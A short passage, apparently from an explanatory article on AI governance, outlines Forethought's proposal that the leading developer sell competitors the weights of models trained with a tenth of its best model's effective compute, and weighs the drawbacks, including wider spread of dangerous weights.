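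Forethought also proposes a way to limit a developer's lead without taking over the company. The leading developer would have to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute (which counts better algorithms as extra computing power) as its best model. This would limit how far competitors could fall behind, while letting the leader keep its newest model, its training recipe and its staff. The rule would transfer finished models rather than know-how, but it would still give more developers dangerous weights and might give the leader less reason to build new models.
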